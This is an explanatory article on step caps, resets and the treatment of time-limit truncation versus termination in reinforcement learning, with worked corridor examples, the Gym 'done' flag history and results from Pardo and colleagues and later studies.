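# Episode time limits and resets in reinforcement learning

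## What are an episode, a step cap and a reset?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Developers usually divide the program's experience into episodes. An episode is one run of interaction with an environment, from a start state until the environment is reset. Some episodes end because something decisive happened, such as a win in a game or a fall by a walking robot. Many others end because they reached a step cap, the maximum number of steps in an episode, which the literature also calls a time limit. After either ending, a reset returns the environment to a start state so that a new episode can begin.

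Caps vary widely between tasks. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues used simulated control tasks. Most had a cap of 1,000 steps, but a short reaching task had a cap of 50. The cap helps determine which situations a program encounters and which later rewards its actions get credit for.

### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. Cell 0 is a pit and cell 6 is the goal. The robot's control program is the agent, and everything outside that program is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state, here the number of the robot's cell, and picks an action, left or right. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is +1 for entering the goal, −1 for entering the pit and 0 for any other move. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can be fixed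 ("always go right") or random ("toss a coin in every cell").

What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given step on, with later rewards usually counting for less. The definition that Pardo and colleagues use can be written compactly as

$$G_t = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{n}\, R_{t+n+1}$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that walks straight from cell 3 to the goal collects 0, 0 and 1, so its return from the start is $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$. A robot that first wastes two steps gets $0.99^4 \approx 0.96$. The value of a state is the return expected from it under a given policy. Cell 3 is worth 0.98 under "always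 go right" and exactly 0 under the coin toss, which leads to the pit as often as to the goal.

The discount keeps the sum finite when there is no last step, and it gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the extremes in a grid world much like the corridor. With $\gamma = 0$, only the move directly into the goal has any value, so an agent two cells away can't tell which way to move. With $\gamma = 1$, left and right have equal value in the middle of the grid, because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later.

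A common discount of 0.99 makes rewards beyond a few hundred steps count for little. A reward 100 steps away is multiplied by $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 300 steps the multiplier is about 0.05, and at 500 it is below 0.01. If an agent earns 1 on every step forever, its return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and the rewards after the first 300 steps contribute about 5 of that. Murphy also interprets a discount of 0.99 as assuming a 1% chance that the interaction ends at each step.

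A discount acts as a soft time limit, but it counts from the present step, whereas a step cap counts from the start of the episode. At step 990 of a 1,000-step episode, only ten rewards remain before the cap. If the agent receives the same reward at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, about 90% of the discounted return it would get without the cap comes from rewards after step 1,000.

### Learning from estimates or from complete returns

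An agent does not know these values at the outset and has to estimate them. Monte Carlo methods take the direct route. They play the episode to its end, add up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and move the estimate for that state towards the sum. Q-learning does not wait for the end. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and after every step it applies

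$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. The target is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the robot walks straight to the goal several times. On the first walk, only the last move earns a reward, so the estimate for going right from cell 5 rises to 0.5 and the others stay at zero. On the second walk, the move from cell 4 to cell 5 has a target of $0.99 \times 0.5$, so its estimate rises to about 0.25. The estimate for going right from cell 3 doesn't rise until the third walk. A Monte Carlo learner would have raised all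 three estimates after the first walk.

Complete returns also have drawbacks. Murphy points out that they add up many random rewards, so they vary a lot from one episode to the next, and the learner can't update anything until the episode ends. Bootstrapping avoids the wait, but it builds on its own errors and can diverge when a neural network replaces the table. Intermediate methods add up the actual rewards for some number of steps and then bootstrap from the state they have reached.

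When an episode ends, a Monte Carlo learner has only the rewards collected so far, and it uses them as the whole return unless someone corrects for the rewards that would have followed. A bootstrapping learner needs a value for the state in which the episode stopped, either zero or an estimate.

### Endings that belong to the task and endings that do not

The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains much of the field's shared software, sorts tasks by how they end in *Deep Dive: Gymnasium Step API* (2023). A finite-horizon task lasts a fixed number of steps, as when the robot has exactly 20 steps to pick up as many coins as it can from the corridor floor. An indefinite-horizon task ends at an uncertain time, as the walk to the goal or the pit does. A continuing task never ends, as when a robot patrols the corridor day and night and earns a reward per lap.

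Developers put step caps on all of them. An untrained robot may pace between cells 2 and 4 for thousands of steps, and without a cap the patrol would be a single endless episode. Caps also make experience easier to process in batches, and the more frequent resets can vary the situations the agent sees. But a cap of 20 steps means different things in different tasks. In the coin race, the limit is part of the task, and no more reward is available at step 21. In the patrol, the robot could have earned the same reward at step 21 as at step 20, and the limit exists only to make training more convenient.

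Termination is an ending that belongs to the task, such as death or success, after which no reward can follow. Truncation is an ending imposed from outside the task, when more reward could still have followed. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) draws the distinction slightly differently, with termination depending on the state the agent has reached and truncation depending on the time.

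That works as a rule of thumb, but it has exceptions in both directions. The Farama Foundation notes that the coin race terminates even though it ends when time runs out, and that its agent needs to observe the remaining time. Conversely, the foundation counts it as truncation when a robot crosses a physical boundary unrelated to its task, although that ending depends on the robot's position. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning (DQN) Tutorial* (Paszke and Towers, 2017) says that CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, terminates if the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. The designer has to decide whether a boundary is part of the task, since the physics doesn't determine it.

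The choice between termination and truncation can change which behaviour is best. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish is a termination, the best policy may cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later, because nothing after the finish affects the return. If the finish is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, so it gives up some reward during those laps but finishes more safely.

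### When to stop, what the stop is worth, where to start again

An episode boundary combines three choices that designers can make separately: when the episode stops, what value the learner assigns to the stop, and where the next episode starts.

Suppose the robot is in cell 4 when it reaches a cap of nine steps. The cap only prevents a tenth step. The designer still has to decide whether future reward enters the learner's target for the ninth step as zero or as 0.99 times the estimated value of cell 4. The designer also has to decide where the robot starts next. It can go back to cell 3, move to a random cell, or stay in cell 4 with no reset. The rule that decides where an episode begins is called the start-state distribution. Any of these starting rules can be combined with either value.

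White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, formally separates the reset from the discount that ends the return. Textbooks usually model the end of an episode as an extra absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and which gives no reward, and the software then "teleports" the agent to a start state. White removes the extra state and lets the discount depend on the transition, $\gamma(s,a,s')$. In White's example, a chain of three states, every step has a reward of −1, and going right from the last state leads back to the first. That move is an ordinary transition with a discount of zero, so its target is the reward alone. The returns are the same as in the textbook version, but the jump to the start now belongs to the environment and the zero discount to the objective, so a designer can change them separately. If that move also has a discount of 0.99, the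 chain becomes a continuing task, in which rewards from the next lap count towards the return from the last step of this one.

It is easy to mix up the effects of these choices in an experiment. Suppose a researcher shortens the cap from 1,000 steps to 200 and nothing else ends the episodes. A million steps of training now contain 5,000 resets instead of 1,000, so the agent sees the start states and nearby states far more often. If the learner gives every cut-off a value of zero, the shorter cap also changes the objective. Any of these changes could cause a difference in the final scores.

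A rollout, the stretch of experience collected for one learning update, can end in the middle of an episode. The environment is not reset when this happens. The learner bootstraps from the next state, and the episode continues in the next rollout. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for assigning credit to actions, therefore has separate rules for termination, truncation and the end of a rollout.

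### How "done" became two flags

OpenAI's Gym, released in 2016, became the standard interface between agents and environments. A program calls `reset` to begin an episode and `step` to take an action. For years, `step` returned an observation, a reward, a flag named `done` and a dictionary of extra information. The flag was true whether the episode had ended on its own or reached the step cap. A separate entry in the dictionary, `TimeLimit.truncated`, recorded whether the step cap was the cause, but the developers found that many implementations ignored it. Those programs set the value of the next state to zero whenever `done` was true, which is wrong after a truncation.

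On 21 July 2022 the developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial". (DQN, the deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.) Only the tutorial from TensorFlow Agents correctly distinguished true endings from truncation. Google had noticed the problem with Gym and designed its own interface, in which a step returns a discount instead of Gym's `done`. Much as in White's construction, the discount is zero at a true ending and keeps its ordinary value when an episode is truncated. Four tutorials are a small sample, though newcomers were likely to copy these ones. The check can't support the much broader claim in the Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* that a majority of deep reinforcement-learning implementations are incorrect.

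The developers had several possible fixes to choose from. In February 2022, *Change done field to integers for handling truncation vs termination* (XuehaiPan, 2022) proposed turning the flag into a number, with 0 for a running episode, 1 for termination and 2 for truncation. A similar idea was a custom true-or-false value that also stored why the episode ended. The developers rejected both because old code would have kept ignoring truncation without raising an error, so its owners would have had no prompt to fix it. They thought Google's solution had much the same weakness. It would also have put the discount, which belongs to the learning problem, into a library meant to describe environments and stay neutral about how to solve them.

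In April 2022 a Gym contributor, arjun-kg (2022), proposed that `step` return five values: observation, reward, `terminated`, `truncated` and extra information. The reviewers disagreed about how much disruption to accept. One worried that online tutorials and university courses would suddenly fail, while another objected that supporting both formats made the code needlessly complex. As a compromise, the old format at first remained the default, with a warning. Version 0.26 then made the five values standard, which broke code written for the old format, and Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, kept them.

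For the learner the repair comes down to one word. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the wrong and the right target for a value estimate, which in slightly simplified form are:

```
wrong: target = reward + gamma * (1 - done) * next_value
right: target = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * next_value
```

Both flags can be true at once, for instance if the robot falls into the pit on the step that reaches the cap. The right-hand side of the corrected line uses only `terminated`, so future rewards count as zero in this case.

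New software now commonly makes this distinction. The PyTorch tutorial by Paszke and Towers, updated in June 2025, discards the next state only after a termination. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library for running many environments at once on fast hardware, returns both flags and notes that recent versions of a similar library, Gymnax, do so too. In parallel training, the environments reset themselves as soon as an episode ends, so the observation returned after a truncation already belongs to the next episode. A learner that bootstrapped from it would assign the value of cell 3 to the robot cut off in cell 4. *Jaxnasium* therefore stores the last observation of the old episode separately so that the learning algorithm can use it.

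## How should a learner value the moment when time runs out?

At a step cap, a learner should either count future reward as zero or use its own estimate, depending on why the cap exists. Pardo and colleagues worked out the right treatment for each case and measured what happens to agents trained with the wrong one.

In the coin race, a value of zero after the time limit is correct, but the agent has to know how much time is left, because it can reach a coin three cells away with five steps left but not with two. In the patrol, a learner that assigns zero value to the robot's future after the time limit is solving a different task from the one the designer intended.

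### Two targets for two kinds of limit

Take the limit that belongs to the task. Let $T$ be the cap and $t$ the number of steps already taken. The value of a state now depends on the remaining time $T-t$ as well as on the state itself. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to $s'$, the target for a learner that bootstraps from the next state is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends, for whatever reason} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

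where $\hat v$ is the learner's current estimate of the value. Pardo and colleagues call this time-awareness. In their neural-network experiments it meant adding one number to the observation, the remaining time scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the cap never varies, the elapsed time would do as well, and the agent could count the steps itself.

An agent that can't observe the time remaining suffers from state aliasing, where situations with different prospects look identical to it. It has one value estimate for cell 3, whether fifty steps remain or one. Some updates to that estimate include future reward and others don't, so the estimate settles at an average that is wrong for most moments in the episode. The observation lacks the Markov property because it omits the time remaining, which affects what happens next.

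To an agent that cannot observe how much time has passed, the time limit looks like a random chance of the episode ending that depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stays in its start state for the whole episode, one in every $T$ steps from that state ends the episode, but if it always leaves at once, none do. The environment therefore seems to change whenever the policy changes.

When the limit is only a training convenience, the target becomes

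$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ends the episode} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the step cap} \end{cases}$$

In partial-episode bootstrapping, when a time limit cuts an episode short, the learner still counts the estimated value of the state it had reached. The corrected line of code in the Farama Foundation's tutorial follows the same rule. The agent doesn't need to know how much time remains, because that has no bearing on the task. The rule also applies to other endings imposed from outside the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) applies it to emergency stops, and the same question of how to value the cutoff arises when a language model's answer hits a length limit.

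### One state, one reward per step

A task with a single state shows how large the error can be. The agent receives a reward of 1 on every step, the discount factor is 0.99, and training episodes stop after 50 steps. Without the time limit, the value of the state is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. A learner with partial-episode bootstrapping converges to this value, because every target is $1 + 0.99\,v$, where $v$ is the current estimate, and the target equals the estimate only when $v = 100$.

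Now suppose the learner treats the cap as a termination and can't see the clock. Out of every 50 steps, 49 have the target $1 + 0.99\,v$ and the last has the target 1. The estimate stops drifting when it equals the average target:

$$v = \tfrac{49}{50}\,(1 + 0.99\,v) + \tfrac{1}{50}\cdot 1 = 1 + 0.9702\,v$$

so $v = 1/0.0298 \approx 33.6$. The cap has had the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.97.

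A Monte Carlo learner, which averages complete returns, ends up lower still. From a step with $k$ rewards left to collect, the return is $(1-0.99^k)/0.01$. Each $k$ from 1 to 50 occurs once per episode, so the average is

$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}\frac{1-0.99^{k}}{0.01} = 100\left(1 - \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} 0.99^{k}\right)$$

The last sum is about 39.1, which gives $100 \times (1 - 0.782) \approx 21.8$.

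The two estimates differ because the bootstrapping learner uses its own estimate as the value of the next state. This amounts to assuming that every step has a 2% chance of ending the episode, however long the episode has already run. Under that assumption, an episode lasts another 50 steps on average. In the actual data, a step picked at random has 25.5 steps left on average, counting itself.

If the 50-step limit were part of the task, both estimates would be wrong, because the true value would fall from 39.5 at the start of the episode to 22.2 with 25 steps left and 1 on the last step. A time-aware learner can represent all of these values.

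An error in the estimated value can affect the agent's behaviour only when the agent has a choice. Suppose that before its first step it can choose between a single reward of 36 and the stream of rewards. The stream is worth 100 if it has no limit and 39.5 if it really stops after 50 steps, so the agent should choose the stream in both cases. If it estimates the stream's value at 33.6 or 21.8, it will choose the single reward instead.

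### Three tasks in which the clock changes the best action

Pardo and colleagues built several small tasks to isolate these effects. In the Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 on every later step. With a cap of ten steps, the total reward is 1 for a jump on the tenth step, 0 for a jump on the ninth and −8 for a jump on the first. A time-aware agent can learn to wait for nine steps and then jump. An agent without the clock can't tell the tenth step from the first, so the best it can do is never jump. Using complete returns instead of bootstrapping doesn't help, because the observation still doesn't include the time.

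The second task is a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. Episodes start in a random cell and last at most three steps. The learner used tabular Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 and trained on random actions until its estimates converged. The time-aware version learned the best policy for a three-step game, which is to walk to the nearest goal if there is time and otherwise to stay put.

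The version without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not reach it in time, because it overestimated the value of cells that were too far away. Cells next to the large goal converge to 49. For cells further out, a third of the moves happen on the last step and the other two-thirds bootstrap from the next cell, so each additional step of distance multiplies the value by $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.99 = 0.66$ and then subtracts 1. That gives 31.3 at two steps from the goal, 19.7 at three and 12.0 at four. An agent four steps away can't reach the goal within a three-step episode, so moving towards it only loses points. Its estimate is still 12 because bootstrapping passes value outwards from cells where the goal is within reach.

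Partial-episode bootstrapping on the same three-step episodes produced a third policy, which heads for the goal worth 50 from every cell. This is the best policy if there is no time limit, and the learner found it even though no training episode was long enough to reach that goal from the far cells. When an episode was cut off, the learner used the estimated value of the cell where it stopped, which let it combine short episodes into a longer route. The standard learner's policy was best for neither version of the task.

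In the Queue of Cars, the agent drives behind slow traffic and must reach an exit nine slots ahead, which gives a reward of 1. Staying in the queue moves the car forward 50% of the time and carries no risk. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. If the car stays where it is the remaining 10% of the time, an agent that always overtakes passes each slot safely with probability 8/9, so it reaches the exit only about 35% of the time, even with unlimited time. An agent that always queues is certain to arrive eventually but needs 18 steps on average. The agent should therefore queue until time runs short and then start overtaking.

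The learner in this task was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. When its input included the remaining time, PPO learned to adjust its risk to both the time left and the distance to the exit. When the input left out the remaining time, PPO learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions for each position, and this mixture differed between random seeds.

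### The photo finish

In the same comparison on standard simulated robots, with ten seeds per task and a discount factor of 0.99, PPO without the clock often kept pace with the time-aware version early in training and then levelled off, for example on a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to the agents' improvement. A robot that falls after 100 steps never reaches the 1,000-step limit, but a competent one reaches it in nearly every episode, and from then on its returns vary for reasons it can't observe. With no discounting, the conflict between early and late returns is much larger, and PPO without the clock often collapsed.

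In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. With a cap of 300 steps, the time-aware agent hopped efficiently, then dived forward just before the end. The paper calls this a "photo finish", after a sprinter's lunge at the line. A fall normally forfeits all the reward the robot could have earned afterwards, but in the last few steps almost none remains, and a dive gains some distance. The agent without the clock didn't learn to dive because it couldn't tell the last steps from step 100, when a dive would forfeit far more reward. With no discounting, this agent sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus.

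The dive is correct if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps. If the designer wanted a robot that walks for as long as necessary and introduced the cap only to speed up training, the dive is a fault, and adding the clock to the observation made it possible. Time-awareness therefore makes the agent better at the capped task, while partial-episode bootstrapping makes it better at the task without the cap.

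### Training on short episodes for a task without an end

To test the second remedy, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and the two-legged walker on episodes of 300 steps and then let them run for up to a million. PPO scores each action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. It usually computes this by combining estimates that look different numbers of steps ahead. Pardo and colleagues made one change to PPO, which was to add the value of the last state when the environment resets without a termination. The calculation still has to stop at the end of the episode, whether or not it ended in a termination, so that rewards from the next episode don't count towards this one. The credit-assignment routines in *rl-triton* cut the running sum at both kinds of ending and treat them differently only in the value they use for the successor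 state.

On both robots, the agents with partial-episode bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO, in a comparison that included PPO trained with the usual cap of 1,000 steps. The paper's introduction reports that a Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time.

The learning curves show the discounted sum of rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the reward is steady, about 95% of that sum comes from the first 300 steps, so the curves mostly measure how well the robots move within the length of their training episodes. They are good evidence that the correction improves learning. The two-hour run is the evidence that the robots keep going long after the time limit.

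The Infinite Cube Pusher measures performance beyond the cap more directly. The agent controls a ball and must push a cube to a target. Each time the cube arrives, the agent earns 1 and the target moves somewhere else, so the task never ends. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. Test episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the score was the number of targets reached. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO. The task is hard for standard PPO because it assigns zero value at step 50. If the cube reaches its first target at step 45, the agent gets almost no credit for being well placed to push it to the next one.

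### Old timeouts in a replay buffer

Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of them, so each transition can be used many times. Shangtong Zhang and Richard Sutton reported in 2017 that a large buffer can badly slow learning. One of their examples was a gridworld with a fixed start and goal, a penalty of 1 per step and a cap of 200 steps. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result with tabular Q-learning, averaged over 30 seeds, and then changed only the treatment of the cap. With partial-episode bootstrapping, learning was much faster and the buffer's size made almost no difference.

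In this task, each step gives a reward of −1, so a cell 40 steps from the goal should have a value of around −40, or somewhat closer to zero with discounting. If the agent runs out of time there and the learner treats this as a termination, the target is −1, the same as for stepping into the goal. The learner therefore overestimates the value of the cells where the agent happened to be when time ran out. In the single-state task, the same mistake made the value too low because the rewards were positive.

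If the learner treats timeouts as terminal, a replay buffer prolongs the resulting errors. An untrained agent wanders and often reaches the time limit, while a better one reaches the goal in time. A small buffer soon discards the early timeouts, but a large one keeps replaying them long after the agent has stopped wandering. Pardo and colleagues argue more generally that stored transitions become obsolete because how often timeouts occur in each state depends on the policy. If the learner instead bootstraps at the time limit, a timeout is an ordinary transition and stays valid even if the policy later changes.

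### A gain in one study and no effect in another

Two studies in 2020 tested the correction on simulated walking robots and got conflicting results. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020), a study of how environment design affects learning, used TD3, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, in the PyBullet simulator. Episodes were capped at 1,000 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten seeds. Bootstrapping at the cap, which the paper calls the "infinite bootstrap" trick, improved results significantly. The gain was largest for Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Both reach the time limit more readily than the other robots, as one would expect if the timeouts cause the problem. HalfCheetah has no terminal condition for falling, so all its episodes end at the cap.

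In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) found no effect from giving special treatment to episodes "abandoned" at the time limit. They trained over 250,000 agents to study more than 50 design choices in algorithms that learn only from recent experience. For the choices that concern time, they drew 2,000 random configurations for each of five robots, varying the discount factor (0.95, 0.97, 0.99 or 0.999), the number of times each action repeats, the learning rate and the treatment of abandoned episodes. They trained each configuration with three seeds, for a total of 30,000 agents, and compared the 95th-percentile scores with and without the special treatment.

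In experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the discount factor mattered a great deal, but the way they handled episodes cut off at the step limit did not. They think this is probably because the limit of 1,000 steps is quite high, and they conclude that such episodes need no special handling when the limit is large.

The length of the cap can't be the whole explanation, since Reda and colleagues also used 1,000 steps and did see a gain. Several other things differed between the studies:

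- TD3 draws repeatedly on stored transitions, so it may return to the same faulty target many times. The other study's agents discarded their experience after each round of updates.
- The scores of Andrychowicz and colleagues average performance over the whole of training, including the early period in which most robots fall long before the cap. In a million steps of training, an agent can reach a cap of 1,000 at most a thousand times.
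- The corrections were not identical. Reda and colleagues bootstrapped from the state after the last step. Andrychowicz and colleagues set the target for the last state to the network's current estimate for it and set the advantage of the last action to zero, which also discards whatever the last reward could have taught.
- The simulators differed too, and neither study varied any of these factors together with the treatment of the cap.

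The null result therefore applies to PPO-like training on robot tasks with long time limits, at the discount factors that work best for those tasks. It does not conflict with Pardo and colleagues' experiments on time-unlimited tasks, in which PPO trained with shorter limits of 50 and 300 steps.

### When the error is small

The single-state task gives a rough guide to when the cap matters. For a learner that treats the cap as a termination and bootstraps one step at a time, the ratio of the estimate to the true value is

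$$\frac{v_{\text{learned}}}{v_{\text{true}}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\gamma}{T(1-\gamma)}}$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. The error is small if the time limit is many times longer than that.

| Discount factor | Cap of 50 steps | Cap of 300 steps | Cap of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 72% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 34% | 75% | 91% |
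| 0.999 | 5% | 23% | 50% |

*Learned value as a share of the true value, for a constant reward.*

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cap of 1,000 steps, the learner's estimate is 91% of the true value, which fits Andrychowicz and colleagues' explanation. At 0.999 it is only half. Their experiment included 0.999, but the published comparison pools all four discount factors, so it could hide a benefit at the highest one. How long a cap effectively is depends on the discount factor, and raising the discount factor to make an agent more far-sighted makes the error at the cap worse.

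Observations that hint at the elapsed time can also reduce the confusion. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to estimate roughly how long a robot has been running from how far forward it has moved, and that an agent with a memory of past observations can make a similar estimate. In other tasks, the same state rarely comes up at two different times. In Atari games, agents may hardly ever reach the five-minute limit. These factors help explain why agents without a clock often do reasonably well on tasks where the limit is real.

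Clues to the time are less helpful when the limit is artificial. They let the learner work out when the cap is coming, and if it assigns zero value to everything afterwards, it can learn accurate values for the time-limited task instead of the intended one. In Hopper, those values would give it a reason to dive. The clues reduce state aliasing, but the learner's values still omit the rewards that would follow the cap.

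Strong discounting also makes another remedy possible, which is to run the episode on until the missing rewards no longer matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this with an "extended step limit". If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, then stopping at step $T^{\text{ext}}$ instead of $T$ leaves an error of at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{\,T^{\text{ext}}-T}}{1-\gamma}$$

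in the return from any step before $T$. In the single-state task with a discount factor of 0.99, bringing the error below 1 takes 459 extra steps beyond the original 50. With a discount factor of 0.95 it takes 59. This approach doesn't depend on an accurate value estimate at the cut-off, which partial-episode bootstrapping does. If the agent has rarely visited the states in which its episodes stop, the estimate there may be poor, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied start states for this reason.

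### From open question to standard practice

Recent work mostly adopts the correction without retesting it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping through time limits as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that most codebases from before 2022 relied on the single `done` flag, so older results deserve more caution.

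The closest recent follow-up is *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026), which examines why soft actor-critic (SAC), another algorithm with a replay buffer, performs worse than PPO when thousands of simulated robots train in parallel. One cause it identifies is treating timeouts as failures, which biases the value estimates.

The repair takes more care with a replay buffer than it does with PPO. PPO can compute the value of the cut-off state once, add it to the target and discard the data soon afterwards. SAC may come back to the same transition much later, when both its value estimates and its policy have changed, and a stored value would then be out of date. Sabatini and colleagues therefore store the state itself, as it was just before the reset, together with two flags. Let $d$ be 1 if the episode ended for any reason and $b$ be 1 if it ended by timeout. The learner multiplies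 the value of the next state by

$$m = b + 1 - d$$

which is 1 during an episode, 0 after a failure and 1 after a timeout. It recomputes the value with the current networks each time it samples the transition.

With the timeout correction and three other changes, SAC matched PPO on four-legged robots and outperformed it on humanoids, in tests that covered seven robot models and included rough terrain. The other changes were tighter limits on the robots' actions, less random movement at the start of training, and learning targets that include rewards from several steps ahead. Sabatini and colleagues didn't report results with only the timeout correction removed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from it.

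## What does an agent learn when death or failure ends the episode?

When an episode really terminates, the learner should count future reward as zero. Whether death deters an agent therefore depends on the total reward it would have received in the rest of the episode, since dying ends both further rewards and further penalties.

### When ending the episode is the best move

Suppose an agent can either end the episode for a final reward $r_{\text{end}}$, or carry on, receive a reward $r$ and reach a state $s'$. If $v(s')$ is the value of that state under the best policy, the agent should end the episode whenever

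$$r_{\text{end}} > r + \gamma\, v(s')$$

The rule is the same whether the ending is a win, a fall or a human operator pressing a stop button.

A longer version of the corridor shows how much the per-step reward matters. The robot starts in cell 1, between the pit in cell 0 and the goal 30 steps away in cell 31. It gets a constant reward on every step, plus another 10 for entering the goal, and the pit has no penalty of its own. There is no discounting, and the cap of 1,000 steps is part of the task.

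| Constant reward per step | Jump into the pit | Walk to the goal | Wander until the cap | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −20 | −1,000 | Pit |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Goal |
| +1 | 1 | 40 | 1,000 | Wander |

*Total reward for three plans in the long corridor.*

Designers often give a reward of −1 per step to make an agent hurry, but here the quickest way to end the penalties is to fall into the pit. Discounting doesn't help much. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking to the goal has a return of about −18.6, still far below the −1 for the pit. Without discounting, an extra penalty of more than 19 for the pit would make the robot walk to the goal again.

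If the constant is $c$, the totals are $c$ for the pit, $30c+10$ for the direct walk and $1000c$ for wandering. The pit wins when $c$ is below about −0.34. Wandering beats the direct walk when $c$ is above about 0.01, so even a tiny bonus for staying alive can teach the robot to wander instead of heading for the goal. With a bonus of +1 per step, a robot that observes the clock can do even better by waiting until step 1,000 to enter the goal, for a total of 1,010.

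Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $cN$ to the return of an episode with $N$ steps. If every episode has the same length, all policies gain the same amount and the best one stays the best. If the agent's actions affect the length, a positive constant rewards longer episodes and a negative one penalizes them. Suppose the robot stayed in the pit or the goal once it got there and kept collecting the constant until step 1,000. Reaching the goal would then return $1000c+10$ and the other two outcomes $1000c$ each, so the goal would be better by 10 for any $c$.

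Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and show that this is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever. If no reward is negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore reverses the agent's behaviour, although it would have no effect in a world without death.

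The paper also covers AIXI, an idealised agent that has to learn about its environment in a single life. AIXI has only ever observed itself surviving, so its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance is. Resets remove this problem because an agent in ordinary training dies thousands of times, and every death goes into its data.

### Lost lives in Atari games

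In many Atari games the player has several lives, and the game ends when the last is lost. In its 2015 paper on DQN, DeepMind treated each lost life as a termination during training, but let test episodes last for the whole game. The paper mentioned this only briefly, but Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, found it essential when they tried to reproduce the results.

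One experiment compared agents trained for 50 million steps with and without the life-loss signal. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the agent with the signal improved much faster. The agent without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, but with much higher variance. In Seaquest, a more complex game with longer episodes, the agent with the signal did significantly better throughout.

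Treating a lost life as a termination helps because game over usually comes long after the mistake. If an agent misses the ball with several lives left, its discounted return barely changes. Nearly all Atari games give positive rewards, so counting no future reward after a lost life marks the step as bad.

Treating a lost life as the end of the episode exaggerates how bad the step was. Suppose a position is worth 22 if the agent survives the next step, and 20 if it loses a life and continues with another. Losing the life lowers the value by 2, but the learner will record a drop of 22 because it counts no reward after the episode ends.

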